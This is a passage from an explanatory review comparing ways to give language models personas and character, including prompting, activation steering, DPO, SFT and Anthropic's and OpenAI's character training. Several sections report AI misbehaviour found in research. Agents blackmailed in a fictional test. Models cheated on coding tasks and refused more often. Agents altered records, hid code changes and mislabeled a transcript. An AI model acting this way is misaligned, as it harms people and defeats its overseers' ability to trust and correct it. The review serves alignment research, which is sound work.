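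Describing the persona worked less well than giving examples of it. Naming the persona in the prompt lowered the score to 53.9%, and adding a one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%. Scores were all lower on the larger Llama-2-13B, at 55.4% with no examples, 71.0% with random examples and 76.0% with PICLe.

One result suggests that examples in the prompt can teach a model something other than the persona. Choi and Li combined the "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" statements and gave the model three examples from each set. Its answers matched the combined answer key 99.3% of the time. Nobody could consistently hold both attitudes, so the model may have learned to recognize how each set of statements was written.

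Choi and Li also put the test questions directly to the fine-tuned copy, which scored 65.5%, the same as the original. The copy had learned to write statements of both kinds but had never seen a Yes or No answer to one, so its score isn't evidence against training on such answers. Choi and Li didn't train a model on the answers, so we can't tell from their study whether three examples work as well as that training would.

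Choosing the examples took about a minute and a half per persona, including the fine-tuning. The persona lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt, where they take up space in every request.

Prompts also have clear limits on models newer than Llama-2. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, five right-leaning examples in the prompt hardly changed GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects. Most models that Yang and colleagues tested described an assigned persona better than they acted on it.

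### Steering against preference training

Activation steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internal activity. In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) compared steering with DPO at answering a questionnaire as a particular person would. They used 307,313 volunteers' answers to 120-item and 300-item versions of the same Big Five questionnaire. For each of 300 representative people, they adjusted the model with the short version and tested it with the long one.

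They looked for the persona in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They ran statements through the model, each followed by Yes or No, and trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell the two answers apart. They used the weights of the best 24 classifiers as steering directions, then searched for the steering strength that brought the model's answers closest to the person's.

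The score for each trait is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's on the five-point scale. The composite score is the sum of the five trait scores, so dividing it by five gives the average distance per item. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Composite score (lower is better) | Average distance per item |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 4.41 | 0.88 |
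| Ordinary fine-tuning, all weights | 4.89 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA | 4.94 | 0.99 |
| The person's answers in the prompt | 5.96 | 1.19 |
| DPO | 7.45 | 1.49 |

Steering beat DPO by a wide margin and took about a fifth of the time, but DPO did so badly that it is a poor baseline. If a person's answers were spread evenly over the five options, a model that always gave the middle answer would be off by 1.2 points on average, and one that guessed at random would be off by 1.6. The DPO models were off by 1.49 on average, which is closer to random guessing than to always giving the middle answer.

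The preference pairs probably explain much of this. Zhu and colleagues paired each answer with its opposite, such as "very accurate" with "very inaccurate", and dropped neutral answers because they have no opposite. Such pairs can teach a model which side to take, but not whether the person would say "moderately" or "very". Training also ran for 250 steps of 16 examples, or more than 30 passes over at most 120 items. After so many passes, likelihood displacement could have moved probability to answers outside the pairs.

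Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, and steering beat it by only about a tenth of a point per item. On neuroticism, fine-tuning all the weights did better than steering. The test may also have been easier than it looks for every method, because the long questionnaire contains the items of the short one. Zhu and colleagues mention leaving out the repeated items only for their free-text test.

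In the free-text test, the models described how they would act in situations related to new questionnaire items. GPT-4o judged which description fitted the person better, and steering won 41% of comparisons with full fine-tuning and lost 29%. A persona found from Yes and No answers therefore also showed in the model's writing, although that writing was still about questionnaire statements.

A stronger model may not need steering. With only the person's answers in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 4.42, about the same as the steered Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-70B, steering's lead over the same kind of prompt was smaller (4.74 for steering, 5.21 for the prompt).

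In Nie and colleagues' tests on newer small models, fine-tuning did better than both steering and DPO. Neither study used DPO with pairs of Yes and No answers, so neither shows how steering compares with the usual form of statement training.

One practical advantage of steering over any kind of training is that a developer can adjust its strength at any time. In Zhu and colleagues' example of job interview advice for a conscientious introvert, the reply grew from a short paragraph to a nine-point plan and then a twelve-point plan as the strength rose. Strengths above 10 tended to make the computation fail.

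It is less clear that users want a model that resembles them. Five raters compared replies from the original Llama-3-70B with replies from a version steered toward the rater's own personality. They preferred the steered version in 38% of comparisons and the original in about 31%, and called the other 31% ties.

### Dialogues that show a trait

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, object to building personas from questionnaire items. Being "the life of the party" means nothing for a language model because it doesn't go to parties. Using the same questionnaires to create and test a personality can also make a method look better than it is. The researchers wanted models to learn instead from how people with different traits write.

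The researchers started with 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known, and fine-tuned models on them to write like people high or low in each trait. They then used these models to steer Llama-3's choice of words as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday scenarios. Generating a high and a low version for each of the five traits produced 100,000 short dialogues. A classifier recognized the intended trait level in 80.4% of sample posts from the fine-tuned models, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so some of the dialogues probably show their trait only weakly.

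Li and colleagues used the dialogues for both SFT and DPO. For DPO, the rejected answer was the reply from the opposite end of the trait. The table gives results for Llama-3-70B. Trait scores come from a 120-item questionnaire and run from 1 to 5. Reasoning scores are averages over five kinds of test.

| Method | Trait score (high / low persona) | Reasoning (high / low persona) | Math, highly neurotic persona |
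|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.5 | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 4.9 / 1.4 | 49.7% / 50.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT | 4.9 / 1.2 | 60.1% / 59.1% | 59.4% |
| DPO | 4.9 / 1.2 | 48.3% / 53.4% | 22.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training induces personality better than prompting does, but on this model the difference is only 0.2 points at the low end. During the test, the trained models' prompts also specified the trait and its level, so the comparison shows only what training adds to prompting. On the smaller Llama-3-8B, training helped on some traits and hurt on others.

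Scores this close to 5 and 1 would be unusual in a person, so training exaggerated the traits about as much as prompting did. However, Li and colleagues report that after SFT the links between traits, such as which ones tend to rise together, were more like those in people.

The reasoning results are a better argument for SFT. A prompt for a highly neurotic persona halved the model's math score, and the drop was larger with DPO, but the SFT model scored about the same as the original. Li and colleagues compare the traits' effects with psychological findings that neuroticism impairs thinking in people. However, the prompts named the trait, so the models may have been acting out the stereotype that anxious people are bad at math.

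SFT's overall gain of 5.6 points needs similar caution, because nearly all of it came from common-sense questions, where the score rose from 53.7% to 79.4% for high personas. Training on short social dialogues is unlikely to teach that much common sense. The training may instead have made the model's answers easier to score, which would help on any multiple-choice test.

### How Anthropic trains character

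Developers' own methods begin with sentences that look much like persona statements. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the process for Claude 3, the company's first model with what it calls character training:

1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
2. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on one of the traits, for example questions about values or about Claude itself.
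3. With the traits in its prompt, Claude writes several replies to each message.
4. Claude ranks the replies by how well they fit the traits.
5. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings and uses it to train Claude.

In statement training, the model would learn to answer Yes to the sentence about not telling people what they want to hear. In character training, the sentence is a standard for judging replies to other messages. If a user asked for an opinion on a weak business plan, for example, a frank reply would rank above a flattering one. Character training therefore acts on the kind of text that users will see, so the trait doesn't have to generalize from one-word answers to conversations.

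The method needs no human ratings, but it needs a model that can already write in character and recognize when a reply does this well. If Claude misunderstood a trait, the mistake would affect both its replies and its ranking of them. Anthropic relies on researchers to catch such problems by closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior.

Unlike most persona datasets, Anthropic's training also favored broad traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, over particular opinions. Anthropic considered having Claude adopt each user's views, hold centrist views, or claim to have none, but rejected all three. Agreeing with everyone would be insincere, a centrist position is still a single political position, and a model that denies having views would seem more objective than it is. The only trait about AI sentience described it as a difficult and uncertain question, whereas earlier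 training had sometimes taught models to deny being sentient.

Anthropic's account of character training includes no measurements. Many users found Claude 3 more engaging, and Anthropic thinks character training may be partly responsible, but it also says that being engaging is not the same as having a good character.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya and colleagues, 2025) provides and tests a public version of the method. It trained three open models on 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. Each persona starts as a list of first-person statements. In the DPO stage, a stronger model writes the preferred reply with the list in its prompt, and the model in training writes the rejected reply without it. In the self-reflection stage, the model writes about its own character and talks with a copy of itself. SFT on these texts then strengthens the persona.

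Maiya and colleagues let a model choose which of two traits to show in a reply, without naming the trait, and had a judge identify the choice, so the test didn't rely on self-reports. Training changed these choices broadly. When prompts tried to make the models break character, the trained personas held up better than personas from system prompts or activation steering. Scores on common ability tests barely changed.

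Another prompt can easily override a persona that exists only in a prompt, so it is unsurprising that a trained persona is more robust. Statement training also changes the weights, so it might share this advantage, but Maiya and colleagues compared their method only with prompts and steering. Their self-reflection stage is the part of their method most like training on self-descriptions, but they added it to training on replies and did not use it alone.

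Anthropic has since moved from a list of traits to a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, which is written mainly for Claude to read and plays a central part in its training. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the updated constitution, released in January, is meant to help Claude reason about values in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic warns in the document that Claude's behavior may not always match it.

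### Reasons instead of rehearsed answers

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied which kinds of training data change a model's behavior in situations the data doesn't cover. They used older Claude models and a test in which an AI agent in a fictional setting can do serious harm, such as blackmail.

The simplest remedy was to train the model to behave well in dilemmas similar to the test. Its test scores improved, but misbehavior did not fall in separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them. Similarly, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from the training data it misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

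Training on ethical advice worked better. In these conversations, a user faces a hard ethical choice and Claude helps the user think it through, so the dilemma is never Claude's own. Training on them cut misbehavior on the blackmail test to about zero and improved results on the audits. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced misbehavior by more than a factor of three, although the texts looked nothing like the test.

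Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The advice may also have covered a wider range of situations than the near-copies of the test did, and the result alone can't separate these two explanations.

Either explanation counts against training on Yes and No answers, which contain no reasons and all share one form. The experiment with near-copies also resembles how researchers usually use the persona dataset, testing a model on the same kind of statements they trained it on. After such training, a high score on the statements may show as little about a model's character as Claude's good behavior on the blackmail test did.

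### Rewarding good behavior in realistic situations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a different way to make good character generalize. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the replies. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. A good reply avoids updating the whole fleet's software for the sake of appearance.

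Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, rewarded replies that met the criteria, and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the normal mixture. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

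In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the tests were about other subjects. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. On one test, which used coding tasks with no honest solution, the model avoided cheating in 40.0% of cases, up from 13.6%. This resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, with good conduct in one field improving conduct in others.

The content of the conversations wasn't enough to produce this effect. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. Most persona studies lack this control, which separates the effect of the text a model sees in training from the effect of the behavior it learns.

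Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. Refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused.

The model could also have learned to recognize tests. It still did better on 14 of the 16 tests built from real user traffic, but its average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points. That figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice than the 9.1-point average gain across the whole set.

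Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training with a prompt to play a bad medical adviser. This lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the newly trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to play a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had made the model harder to push in a harmful direction without making it ignore instructions.

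After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and by only 0.08 for the new model. This doesn't show that the traits protected the new model, since any long period of reinforcement learning might have done the same. The question is worth settling because Im and Li found that reversed training quickly undid most of what DPO had taught.

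The study gives only modest support to the idea that a model has one overall character that training can improve. If models had such a character, those that scored well on one alignment test should tend to score well on the others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was 0.107, more than chance would produce but still weak. The score for the beneficial traits correlated more strongly with the other tests, at 0.25 on average.

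Despite an average gain of nine points over 53 tests, the model still behaves as it did before in many situations, and nobody has a complete list of them. After making substantial progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic later looked for such situations in simulated workplaces. It found agents that altered records, hid a change to code, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.
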